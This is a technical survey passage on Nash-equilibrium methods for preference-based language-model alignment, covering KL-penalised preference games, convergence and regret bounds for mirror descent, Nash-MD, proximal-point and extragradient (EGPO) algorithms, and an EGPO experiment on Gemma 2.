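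The simple bound δ/β is 1.2 here, much larger than the actual change. Using only the errors in win rates against π* reduces the bound to about 0.52. Neither bound is much use at very small penalty weights, because at β = 0.01 an error of 0.02 in every entry is enough for both to allow the largest possible change.

Developers could instead plan for errors in P directly. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the best penalised payoff when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the preference matrix. The matrix must stay within a given radius of the estimate, measured by the sum of the divergences over all pairs. They want to solve the problem of "fragile consensus", where a policy relies on a preference so slight that a small error could reverse it.

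The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses whose preferences formed a cycle. In each cycle, one preference was 1.5 to 4 percentage points from an even split, and the other two were 25 to 40 points from it. At β = 0.05 and a radius of 0.2, a policy trained on the estimate alone had a worst-case payoff 0.032 below the best possible, while a policy from robust training came within 0.0014 of the best.

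That radius allows errors much larger than reversing a slight preference. Changing a 54% preference to an even split uses only about 0.003 of it, while changing a 75% preference to an even split uses 0.14. Some of the gain therefore comes from protection against large errors. Preparing for errors that don't occur also has a drawback. Policies trained for a radius of 0.4 beat the ordinary policy on no prompts at a radius of 0.05, and on only a quarter of prompts at 0.10.

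Ahmed and colleagues tested the robust policy on a summarisation task, using three language-model judges that had played no part in training. The judges preferred the robust policy's summaries 58% to 73% of the time in five of six comparisons, and were almost evenly split in the sixth. This suggests that robust training helps when the final judges differ from the training judge, although the experiment doesn't test the theoretical guarantee.

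### Why the penalty speeds learning

The stability bound describes how far the policy moves. Another advantage of the penalty is that small policy errors near the equilibrium reduce performance very little.

In the two-response example with p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the best response to every opponent is π*. A player who uses another policy π̂ loses β KL(π̂||π*) in penalised payoff. This loss grows roughly with the square of the error in p. It is about 0.0002 if the developer overestimates p by 0.02, and about 0.0007 if the developer overestimates it by 0.04.

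Without the penalty, the best rival's excess win rate over one half can grow in proportion to the error. Suppose the developer overestimates c's win rate against a by 0.02 in the running example. The best rival then beats the estimated Nash policy 51.0% of the time, an excess of 0.0097. Doubling the error raises the excess to 0.0188.

With n comparisons of a pair, the typical error in its estimated win rate is proportional to 1/√n, so the squared error is proportional to 1/n. A penalised policy's loss can therefore shrink like 1/n, while an unpenalised policy's loss might shrink only like 1/√n. At these rates, reducing the loss to a tenth takes about ten times as many comparisons with the penalty, rather than a hundred times as many without it.

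Zhang and colleagues prove such a rate for a fixed dataset. Their method fits a payoff function to n recorded comparisons by least squares, then finds the equilibrium of the estimated game. Let G be a finite set of candidate payoff functions that includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − α, the duality gap is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) × C × log(|G|/α) / n,

where C measures how well the data cover the comparisons that matter. Earlier methods deliberately assumed low payoffs for responses that were rare in the data, and their guarantees shrank like 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues show that this pessimism isn't necessary.

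They do need unilateral coverage, meaning that the data must be informative about every comparison between a response from the equilibrium policy and any response an opponent might give. Covering only the equilibrium policy's own responses isn't enough, because the learner couldn't rule out that some other response beats them.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that the faster rate isn't specific to the KL divergence. In their model, each response has a list of features, and the preference between two responses depends on a matrix that combines their features. For any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some positive level, the loss is at most proportional to the squared error in the estimate of that matrix. The proof relies on this curvature and the symmetry between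 the players. Without the penalty, the argument gives only a bound proportional to the error itself.

### Learning while collecting comparisons

A developer can also collect comparisons during training and use each result to decide what to compare next. Theorists measure performance in this setting by regret, which is the sum over T rounds of the amount by which the current policy's penalised payoff against its strongest opponent falls below one half. The average loss per round falls like 1/√T if regret grows like √T, and almost as fast as 1/T if regret grows like log T.

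*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) improved the known regret bound for general preferences from order √T to order log T. Its algorithm estimates P from the comparisons so far, computes the penalised equilibrium for that estimate, and samples from it. It needs no extra exploration of uncertain responses because the penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference can produce.

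*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for the same algorithm, which compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference. The paper also studies an algorithm that deliberately tries responses whose win rates are uncertain. Nan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for another exploring algorithm, which must solve the estimated game exactly in every round. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors. In the second and third rows, d measures how often new comparisons can contradict predictions that fitted all earlier ones. In the last row, d is the number of features.

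| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Factor from β at β = 1 | Factor from β at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (Wang and colleagues) | e^(3/β) (log T)²/β | 20 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Exploring (Wang and colleagues) | the smaller of d/β and √(dT) | 1 | 10 |
| Exploring, with exact solutions (Nan and colleagues) | d log T/β | 1 | 10 |
| Greedy, with guaranteed coverage (Lee and colleagues) | the smaller of d⁴(log T)²/(βc) and d²√(T/c) | 1 | 10 |

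The exponential factor in the first row comes from coverage. The equilibrium can make a response up to e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. At β = 1 this factor is at most about 2.7, so samples from the reference remain informative about the equilibrium. At β = 0.1 it can reach about 22,000, so a response that matters at equilibrium may hardly appear in the early data.

These are upper bounds, so a greedy algorithm may have much lower regret than this. Wang and colleagues compared greedy and exploring algorithms in a small simulation with three prompts and three responses, using numerical rewards instead of preferences. The greedy algorithm had lower regret than the exploring one when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when the penalty was very weak.

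Nan and colleagues show that this problem can occur in at least one common method, standard iterative Nash preference optimisation, in which the policy compares its own recent samples and then updates. They construct a game in which this method probably learns nothing useful until the number of samples is exponential in 1/β. At β = 0.01, their result implies that about nine billion samples could leave the duality gap above a fixed constant with probability at least one half. At β = 0.1, the same formula guarantees this only for one or two samples, so the result has little bearing on training with moderate penalties.

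The main algorithm avoids the exponential by searching for opponents that expose poorly tested parts of the game. Its regret over T rounds grows like √T, but the number of comparisons in round t grows like t³. A hundred rounds would take about 26 million comparisons, so its regret per round understates how much data it needs.

Coverage can make these bounds large even without an exponential factor. In the bound by Lee and colleagues, c measures how well an exploration policy covers every direction in feature space, and 1/c is at least d, the number of features. With 100 features, the factor d⁴/c is therefore at least 10¹⁰. The constant C in the offline result can also be large. If each pair of responses has its own unknown preference, and a response makes up one in a million of the data, C is at least several hundred thousand.

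The offline bound also loosens quickly as the penalty weakens. Its factor 1/β + 1/β³ is 2 at β = 1, about 1,000 at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, despite its faster rate, it would improve on a 1/√n bound with the same coverage constant and no factor from β only beyond about a million comparisons.

The faster rates all apply to the penalised game at a fixed β. A developer who wants the unpenalised Nash equilibrium has to reduce β as the data grow, because the penalty can add a loss proportional to β. Balancing that loss against the term 1/(β³n) in the offline bound means reducing β like n^(−1/4), and the bound on the total loss then shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Solving the estimated game without a penalty can do better. If every estimated preference is within δ of the truth, no rival beats the resulting policy with probability greater than 1/2 + δ, and δ shrinks like 1/√n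 when every pair receives a fixed share of the comparisons.

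## Algorithms that compute the equilibrium

The equilibrium condition θ* = θ_ref + Pπ*/β has the unknown policy on both sides. The obvious way to solve it is to put the current policy π into the right-hand side, take the result as the next policy π⁺, and repeat:

θ⁺ = θ_ref + Pπ/β.

Each step replaces the policy with the best response to it in the penalised game. With two responses, one step reaches the equilibrium, because the difference between their win rates doesn't depend on the opponent. With three responses, the method works for some values of β and fails for others.

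### Best responses that go in circles

In the running example with a uniform reference and β = 0.5, the policy starts at the reference and moves to (0.379, 0.310, 0.310), then (0.379, 0.302, 0.319), then (0.377, 0.303, 0.320). The last agrees with the equilibrium to three decimals.

At β = 0.05 the equilibrium is (0.412, 0.164, 0.423), but the policy never gets there.

| Step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
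| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.003 | 0.671 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.489 | 0.448 |
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.344 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.892 | 0.003 | 0.106 |
| 6 | 0.122 | 0.001 | 0.877 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.917 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.873 |

From about step 6, the policy's outputs cycle from mostly c to mostly b (which beats c) to mostly a (which beats b), then back to mostly c.

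The uniqueness proof explains the circling. It used the fact that (π − π*)ᵀP(π − π*) is zero for every policy π. Win rates therefore never push a policy straight towards the equilibrium or straight away from it, only sideways. Near the equilibrium, with the square root of the KL divergence as the measure of distance, each step turns the error by a quarter circle and multiplies its size by ω/β. With three responses,

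ω = s √(π*(a) π*(b) π*(c)),

where s is the sum of the margins around the triangle, 0.6 in the example. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.23, so the error spirals inwards. At β = 0.05 it is 2.03, so even a policy that starts very close to the equilibrium spirals away. The change happens at β ≈ 0.107, which means that the method also fails, slowly, at β = 0.1.

Repeatedly taking the best response converges for any preferences when β is above 1/2. Changing the opponent's probabilities by a total of D changes the best response by at most D/(2β), so each step is smaller than the last. But with β this large, no log-odds can move by more than 2 from the reference, and developers often want a larger change.

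### Smaller steps

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, reject the best-response method as unstable and use mirror descent, which moves only part of the way at each step:

θ⁺ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ.

The step size η is positive, and ηβ = 1 gives back the best-response method. Near the equilibrium, each step now multiplies the error by

√((1 − ηβ)² + (ηω)²).

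The pull towards the reference reduces the error, and the sideways push increases it. With a small step η, the error shrinks overall because the increase depends on the square of η. In the example at β = 0.05, mirror descent started near the equilibrium converges to it for any η below about 7.8, while the best-response method corresponds to η = 20. The best step is about 3.9, which removes 10% of the error per iteration.

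Most of the other methods differ from mirror descent only in the opponent against which they measure win rates. Write ν for that opponent:

θ⁺ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηPν.

Subtracting the equilibrium condition, multiplying each entry by π⁺(y) − π*(y) and adding up gives an exact formula for progress:

KL(π*||π⁺) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π*||π) − (1 − ηβ) KL(π⁺||π) − ηβ KL(π⁺||π*) + η(π⁺ − π*)ᵀP(ν − π*).

Apart from the first term, only the last, the effect of rotation, can be positive. An algorithm has to keep it smaller in magnitude than the two negative terms.

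For mirror descent, ν = π. The cancellation from the uniqueness proof lets π⁺ replace π* in the second bracket, so the rotation term equals η(π⁺ − π*)ᵀP(π − π⁺). Pinsker's inequality bounds this by η √(KL(π⁺||π) KL(π⁺||π*)). The negative terms outweigh it whenever η ≤ 4β/(1 + 4β²), and then

KL(π*||π⁺) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*||π).

Nan and colleagues prove this result. The divergence shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every update (linear convergence), and the step-size limit doesn't depend on the number of responses. The limit has to cover the worst possible preferences, so it is conservative for the running example, allowing a step of only 0.2 at β = 0.05.

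Zhang and colleagues use decreasing steps instead, with η = 2/(β(t + 2)) at update t. They prove that the divergence after T updates is at most 32C²/(β²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of 1 and Bβ, and B is an upper bound on |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| during training. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified a bound like B. It isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on samples, but for exact updates that start at the reference, it holds with B = 1/β, which makes C = 1. This is because each update averages the previous logits with θ_ref + Pπ/β, and win rates lie between 0 and 1, so every logit stays between its reference value and 1/β above it.

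The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of steps. In the example at β = 0.1, the reference has a divergence of 0.05. Constant steps at the limit are guaranteed to reduce it to 0.001 within 100 updates, while the bound for decreasing steps guarantees this only after 3.2 million. Decreasing steps would make more sense if the win rates were noisy, since later updates would average out the noise, but this theorem assumes exact win rates.

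### Averaging the policies

Without a penalty, mirror descent moves away from the equilibrium at every step size. If the equilibrium uses all responses, setting β = 0 gives

KL(π*||π⁺) = KL(π*||π) + KL(π||π⁺),

so the divergence grows with every update that changes the policy. The average of the policies still converges. Vojnović credits the result about averages to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1999) and the one about divergence to James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras (2018).

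The argument that average policies converge uses regret. A player's regret is the amount by which the best fixed response would have beaten their actual choices over all rounds. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the average policies equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds, T. Mirror descent keeps regret of order √T, so the gap shrinks like 1/√T even while the policies themselves circle.

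For a language model, averaging means storing every version produced during training. To answer a prompt, the developer would pick one of the stored versions at random. Each answer requires running only one version, but storage grows with T. Averaging the logits or the network's weights would use fewer resources, but it gives a different policy, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is why developers care about last-iterate convergence.

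Cai and colleagues also give a general conversion that takes a method whose average policy converges and produces one whose latest policy converges. The conversion requires payoffs that are linear in each player's policy. Win rates are linear, but the KL penalty isn't, so the conversion doesn't directly apply to the penalised game.

### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD when they introduced the preference game for language models. It first moves the current policy slightly towards the reference, and then measures win rates against this mixture:

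θ̃ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref

θ⁺ = θ̃ + ηPπ̃.

The mixture is geometric, meaning it averages logits rather than probabilities. Mirror descent has the same first part but uses Pπ instead of Pπ̃.

Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*||π⁺) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*||π) + 2η².

With η = 2/(β(t + 2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Unlike the guarantee that Shani and colleagues had proved for mirror descent, this bound doesn't depend on the smallest reference probability. Later results for mirror descent have removed this advantage.

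If η stays constant, Nash-MD generally converges to the wrong policy. At its fixed point, θ = θ_ref + Pπ̃/β, so the policy is a best response to the mixture rather than to itself. Substituting this into the formula for θ̃ shows that the mixture is the equilibrium for a larger penalty weight, β/(1 − ηβ). In the example with β = 0.1 and η = 1, Nash-MD converges to (0.449, 0.192, 0.359) instead of the equilibrium (0.437, 0.196, 0.366). A smaller η reduces this bias but slows convergence.

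Computing the mixture's exact probabilities requires summing over all possible texts, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a method that pulls each update towards a fixed policy, the magnet. With the reference as the magnet, the next policy maximises its win rate against π minus two penalties, β times its divergence from the reference and 1/η times its divergence from π. In logits,

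θ⁺ = (θ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ)/(1 + ηβ).

The divergence provably shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ per update if η ≤ β/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. Subtracting one half from every win rate leaves the policies unchanged and makes L at most 1/2, so the guarantee holds for any η up to 4β.

Sokota and colleagues also point out that this is mirror descent with a different step size. Dividing by 1 + ηβ turns a magnetic step of η into an ordinary step of η/(1 + ηβ). The limit of 4β then becomes 4β/(1 + 4β²), which is the limit from Nan and colleagues' inequality. The magnet is therefore a convenient way to write the update, but it doesn't make the algorithm faster.

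In their comparison of algorithms, Zhou and colleagues list linear convergence of the last policy for the magnetic method, but only convergence of the average policy, at a rate of 1/T, for mirror descent. By the equivalence above, the last policy converges linearly under both methods in the penalised game. Mirror descent's reputation for cycling comes from the game without a penalty.

Koriyama and Liang give a tighter bound on the rate for preferences that are close to additive. An additive payoff contributes nothing to the rotation term, so only the non-additive part limits the step size. In the running example this part has size 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the guaranteed factor per update improves from 1/1.04 to 1/1.25. If preferences are exactly additive, the best-response method finishes in one step.

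*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies the magnetic update to language models. It keeps the magnet fixed while the policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, then moves the magnet to the resulting policy and repeats the process. Because the magnet moves, the policies approach the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalised game rather than the equilibrium of the original penalised game.

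### The proximal-point method

The rotation term would vanish if ν were the next policy itself, because (π⁺ − π*)ᵀP(π⁺ − π*) is zero. The update would then be

θ⁺ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ⁺,

and the divergence would shrink by a factor of at least 1 − ηβ for any η up to 1/β. The difficulty is that π⁺ appears on both sides, as π* did in the original problem.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first posted in May 2025, builds on this idea. Each round adds a second penalty to the game, (β/ρ) times the divergence from the current policy, and takes the equilibrium of the new game as the next policy. The number ρ sets the step size, with ηβ = ρ/(1 + ρ) in the update above. The new game is easier to solve than the original because its total penalty weight is larger, β(1 + 1/ρ) instead of β.

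In the example at β = 0.05, setting ρ = 1/3 raises the penalty weight to 0.2. The best-response method fails in the original game but converges near the equilibrium of the game with this larger weight, where its multiplier is at most 0.58. With a larger ρ, each round would make more progress but be harder to solve.

An algorithm can solve each round only approximately. Let ε bound the remaining error in a round, measured by the squared spread of the payoff gradient across responses. (At an exact equilibrium the gradient is the same for every response.) The divergence from π* after k rounds is then at most

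(1 + ρ/2)^(−k) KL(π*||π_ref) + 2ε/β².

At β = 0.1, the last term is 200ε, so approximate solutions still have to be quite accurate.

### Extragradient: looking one step ahead

An exact solution for each round may be more than the method needs. Extragradient methods start from the current policy and go through the inner problem only twice. The first pass produces a look-ahead policy, and the second measures win rates against it. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* developed such a method, called predictive update, for two players with any zero-sum payoffs. In March 2025 Zhou and colleagues adapted it to preferences as extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO). The players are interchangeable in a preference game, so EGPO needs only one policy:

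θ^(t+1/2) = (1 − ηβ)θ^(t) + ηβ(θ_ref + (Pπ^(t) + ε^(t))/β)

θ^(t+1) = (1 − ηβ)θ^(t) + ηβ(θ_ref + (Pπ^(t+1/2) + ε^(t+1/2))/β).

The vectors ε^(t) and ε^(t+1/2) are errors in the estimated win rates. Both lines start from θ^(t). The algorithm uses the look-ahead policy only to estimate the win rates after a move, then uses those win rates to update θ^(t).

Suppose β = 0.05 and η = 4 in the running example, with exact win rates and a uniform starting policy. The look-ahead step gives (0.427, 0.286, 0.286), the same result as one step of mirror descent. Against this policy, c wins 48.5% of the time and b wins 42.9%, so the full step gives (0.426, 0.255, 0.319). This already puts more probability on c than on b, as the equilibrium does.

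Near the equilibrium at this step size, an EGPO update multiplies the error by 0.71 and a mirror-descent update multiplies it by 0.90. EGPO estimates win rates twice per update, so the fair comparison is with two mirror-descent updates, which together multiply the error by 0.81. EGPO still reduces the error more, but its advantage is smaller than in a comparison of single updates.

### EGPO's convergence theorem

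Zhou and colleagues prove that if η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), then after T updates

E[KL(π*||π^(T))] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π*||π^(0)) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

|Y| is the number of responses, and σ² describes the size of the errors. With exact win rates σ² is zero, and the policy converges linearly to the equilibrium. With noise, it converges at the same rate until the second term, the noise floor, takes over. Similar bounds hold for the look-ahead policies, for the divergence in the opposite direction and for the duality gap.

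The proof subtracts the equilibrium condition from the second update and multiplies the result by π^(t+1/2) − π*. The win-rate term cancels because the update used the look-ahead policy as its opponent. The remaining rotation depends on two small moves, from π^(t) to π^(t+1/2) and from π^(t+1/2) to π^(t+1), and the negative terms outweigh it when η is small enough.

The step-size limit is a serious problem if Y is the set of all texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, |Y| is about 10^470. The theorem then allows steps of about 10^(−471), and a noticeable improvement would take more than 10^470 updates. Even with three responses and β = 0.1, the theorem requires about 490 updates to reduce the divergence a thousandfold, compared with 180 for mirror descent.

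This dependence comes from the proof, not the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues bound the rotation using the largest row sum of P, which can be as large as |Y|. If they used the largest entry of P − 1/2 instead, 1/2 would replace |Y| in that bound, and the limit would become η ≤ 1/(β + 2) for any number of responses. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods* has a limit of this kind for its original algorithm.

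With exact win rates, the bound on KL(π*||π^(T)) holds for any η ≤ 1/(β + 1/2), which shows extragradient's advantage over mirror descent. At β = 0.1, about 38 extragradient updates guarantee a thousandfold reduction. At β = 0.01, extragradient needs about 350 updates and mirror descent about 17,000. Extragradient's advantage increases as the penalty weakens, because the number of updates needed for the guarantee grows like 1/β for extragradient and like 1/β² for mirror descent.

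### What the noise floor requires

The theorem assumes that the errors average zero given the current policy and that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance σ². A single yes-or-no verdict against a random opponent satisfies both conditions with σ² = 1/4, and an average of n independent verdicts satisfies them with σ² = 1/(4n). The theorem also assumes that the errors are independent across responses. Comparing several responses with the same opponent would break this assumption, but the proof never uses it.

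With three responses and β = 0.1, the floor is about 22/n. A single verdict per estimate therefore gives a floor of about 22, whereas the reference's divergence in the running example is only 0.05, so the bound guarantees no improvement over the reference. Lowering the floor to 0.01 takes about 2,200 verdicts for each response's win rate, and each update estimates these win rates twice. The bound on the duality gap is much looser, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 460,000 verdicts per win rate.

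This floor depends on the number of responses only through a logarithm. For the 10^470 texts above, log(3|Y|) is about 1,083. But the noise assumptions require an estimate for every response at every half-step, including texts that the policy will almost never produce. An algorithm could estimate a few randomly chosen win rates and scale them up to keep the average correct, but the estimates would occasionally be wrong by an amount of order |Y|. Because σ² has to allow for these errors, it would grow almost as fast as |Y|².

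In the theorem as stated, the floor doesn't fall when η does, so a developer would have to collect more comparisons per update to lower it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as an implicit assumption that batches grow during training. However, the theorem's bound is loose. Bounding the product of the noise and the policy change more carefully gives a floor of 8ησ² log(3|Y|)/β under the same step-size limit, so smaller steps reduce the effect of noise but slow convergence.

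The table gives the guarantee from each original proof, where n is the number of responses and T is the number of updates or proximal rounds. Except in the first row, the rates apply to the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the trained policy, and geometric rates multiply its initial value.

| Method | Rate to the equilibrium | Last iterate? | Noise in win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, averaged (Zhang and colleagues) | Duality gap of order 1/√T | No | Not covered |
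| Mirror descent, decreasing steps (Zhang and colleagues) | 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) | Yes | Not covered |
| Mirror descent, constant steps (Nan and colleagues) | (1 − ηβ)^T, η ≤ 4β/(1 + 4β²) | Yes | Not covered |
| Nash-MD, decreasing steps (Munos and colleagues) | 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Yes | Not covered |
| Magnetic mirror descent (Sokota and colleagues) | (1 + ηβ)^(−T), η ≤ 4β | Yes | Not covered |
| Proximal point | (1 + ρ/2)^(−T) | Yes | Errors in solving each round add 2ε/β² |
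| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | (1 − ηβ)^T, η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1) | Yes | Adds 4σ² log(3n)/β |

### From logits to network weights

These updates change each response's logit separately, but a neural network has no separate logit for each response, and changing one weight affects many responses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* therefore also analyses self-play policy gradient, which adjusts the weights directly. The algorithm samples two responses from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and shifts probability towards the preferred one, with a correction for the KL penalty.

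The convergence proof requires βm ≥ G², where G limits how fast the policy can change with the weights and m measures how strongly the gradient responds when the policy is far from its best response. The condition rules out small β because each update changes the opponent as well as the policy, so the best response moves as the algorithm approaches it. It remains unclear whether self-play needs this condition or whether a better proof could remove it.

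Solving each proximal round by self-play avoids the restriction, since the extra penalty can raise the total weight as high as the condition requires. With a single prompt and a separate logit for each response, reaching a penalised loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms. With many prompts and a more general policy, the bound rises to 1/ε⁴, so halving the loss takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

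A simulation with a small network and artificial preferences suggests that the instability is real. It compared EGPO, Nash-MD and two other methods with a practical version of the proximal method, which replaces the previous round's policy with a moving average of past weights. Over 25 random seeds, the proximal version reached the lowest loss, and the loss of every other method rose at times during training. EGPO's single look-ahead step did not stabilise the network, even though it guarantees convergence when each response has its own logit.

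## Training language models towards the equilibrium

Developers can compute the probability that a language model gives an answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, even though the model doesn't store a logit for each answer. The pairwise form of the equilibrium condition needs only these probabilities and some win rates, so developers can turn it into a training loss.

### From the condition to a loss

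For two responses y and y′, let

h(y,y′) = log [π(y)π_ref(y′) / (π(y′)π_ref(y))]

be the amount by which the policy has moved their log-odds away from the reference. At equilibrium, h equals the difference between their win rates divided by β. Zhou and colleagues penalise the squared error in this equation. If ρ is the distribution that supplies the pair and μ is the one that supplies the opponent, their loss is

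L(θ; ρ, μ) = E[(h(y,y′) − ((Pμ)_y − (Pμ)_y′)/β)²],

averaged over pairs from ρ. This generalises the IPO loss, and they call it online IPO when the current policy supplies the pair, the opponent or both.

To find the gradient, hold μ fixed and collect the errors in one vector,

z = θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β.

Each squared term is then (z_y − z_y′)². Its derivative is 2(z_y − z_y′) for the logit of y, the negative of that for the logit of y′, and zero for every other logit. Averaging over pairs gives

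∇L = 2Σ(ρ)z, with Σ(ρ) = E[(1_y − 1_y′)(1_y − 1_y′)ᵀ],

where 1_y is the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. When μ is the current policy, z is the error in the equilibrium condition, and the matrix Σ(ρ) determines how strongly each part of that error affects the update.

If ρ draws both responses uniformly from n possibilities, the gradient is found by subtracting the average entry of z from each entry and multiplying the result by 4/n. A gradient step of size ηβn/4 therefore gives the general update from the previous section, with μ as the opponent. This update is mirror descent if μ is the current policy, and the second half of an EGPO update if μ is the look-ahead policy.

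In the running example with β = 0.1, a policy that starts at the uniform reference has z = (−5.67, −4.67, −4.67), with an average of −5. The gradient is (−0.89, 0.44, 0.44), so gradient descent raises the logit of a and lowers the other two.

The loss also works with yes-or-no labels. For one pair, the gradient is 2(h − D/β)∇h, where D is the difference in win rates. The gradient is linear in D, so replacing D with the difference between the two responses' labels against the same opponent leaves the average gradient unchanged. For example, with two responses, p = 0.7, β = 0.1 and h = 0, the true D is 0.2 and the coefficient of ∇h is −4. With single labels, the coefficient is −20 in 35% of cases, 0 in 50% and +20 in 15%, which also averages −4.

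A different loss can lead to a different policy. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that, with two responses, online direct preference optimisation stops at the equilibrium only if people are evenly split between them. Its logistic loss moves the log-odds by log(p/(1 − p))/β instead of (p − 1/2)/β. For p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the log-odds move by 8.5 instead of 2.

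### Choosing the pair and the opponent

The opponent distribution μ determines which policy training ends at. As long as ρ can produce every response, the gradient is zero only when all entries of z are equal. At that point, the policy is the IPO policy if μ is fixed and the equilibrium if μ follows the current policy. The pair distribution ρ affects only how quickly the different errors shrink, at least when each response has its own logit.

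Calandriello and colleagues introduced online IPO with both the pair and the opponent drawn from the current policy. Each response in the pair can then serve as the other's opponent, so one comparison is enough. The loss for a labelled pair becomes

(h(preferred, rejected) − 1/(2β))².

Calandriello and colleagues proved that its expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a player's penalised payoff against a copy of itself.

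A disadvantage of sampling pairs from the current policy is that the probabilities of rare responses change slowly. The gradient for response y is 4π(y) times the difference between z_y and the policy's average z. If one of three responses has a probability of 1%, the multiplier is 0.04, compared with 4/3 under uniform sampling. A good response whose probability has become very low therefore takes a long time to recover. Uniform sampling avoids this, but almost every string drawn uniformly would be gibberish.

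Some methods draw opponents from Nash-MD's mixture of the current policy and the reference, but they have to approximate this mixture. Calandriello and colleagues average the two models' logits at each token. The resulting distribution differs from the exact mixture because this method normalises each token's probabilities without accounting for the text that could follow.

### Stopping the gradient through the opponent

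When the current policy supplies the opponents, μ depends on θ, but the training program treats the sampled opponents as fixed. This is called stopping the gradient.

Self-play training must hold the opponent fixed when computing the gradient. A player's penalised payoff is its win rate minus β times its divergence from the reference policy. If the gradient also accounted for changes in the opponent, the win rate would be constant at 1/2, because a policy wins half the time against itself. Only the penalty would then have a gradient, and training would return the policy to the reference. With the opponent held fixed, the gradient measures which changes to the policy would help against the current opponent.

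The squared loss tolerates a varying μ better, since its exact value is still zero only at the equilibrium. But using single verdicts raises the average loss by the variance of the verdict difference divided by β², and this variance depends on the opponents. A gradient through μ would therefore also favour policies whose answers make the judge's verdicts easier to predict.

### Inner optimisation

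Zhou and colleagues contrast their loss with methods that solve a separate optimisation problem at every step. In Nash-MD, the next policy maximises η times its win rate against the mixture, minus its divergence from that mixture. A formula gives this policy when each response has its own logit, but finding it with a neural network takes another training run. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) also solves a separate problem in each round, minimising a squared loss whose solution is the mirror-descent update.

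In practice, developers take a few gradient steps on each inner problem before starting the next. The next problem then starts from an inexact policy, and the errors can accumulate. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD takes only one inner step. The online IPO loss needs no inner problem, because one gradient step with the right step size is the complete update.

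That equivalence holds only when each response has its own logit. In a network, the online IPO step is also an approximation, so the difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Inner optimisation also lets a developer take many gradient steps on one batch of comparisons, whereas a strict single-step method needs new responses and comparisons for every step.

### The EGPO experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters. They trained one copy on public preference datasets to predict which of two answers people prefer, and treated its predictions as the true preferences. They fine-tuned another copy on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and used it as both the reference and the starting policy. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. The penalty weight was 0.1 and answers had at most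 64 tokens.

Each method ran for 10 epochs. After every epoch, the policy and the reference each generated ten answers to each of 100 test prompts, and the classifier compared them. Zhou and colleagues then took each method's two best checkpoints against the reference and compared these with one another. They left out methods designed for the unpenalised game. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method beats reward-based training on several benchmarks.

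| Method | Source of pairs | Best epoch against the reference | Last epoch against the reference | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Nearly uniform | 77.4% | 75.2% | – |
| Nash-MD, online IPO loss | Nearly uniform | 72.9% | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Mirror descent, online IPO loss | Nearly uniform | 72.8% | 70.7% | 56–58% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Current policy | 71.9% | 66.3% | 51–53% |
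| Online IPO, own pairs | Current policy | 66.8% | 65.2% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | Current policy | 55.2% | 53.1% | 74% |

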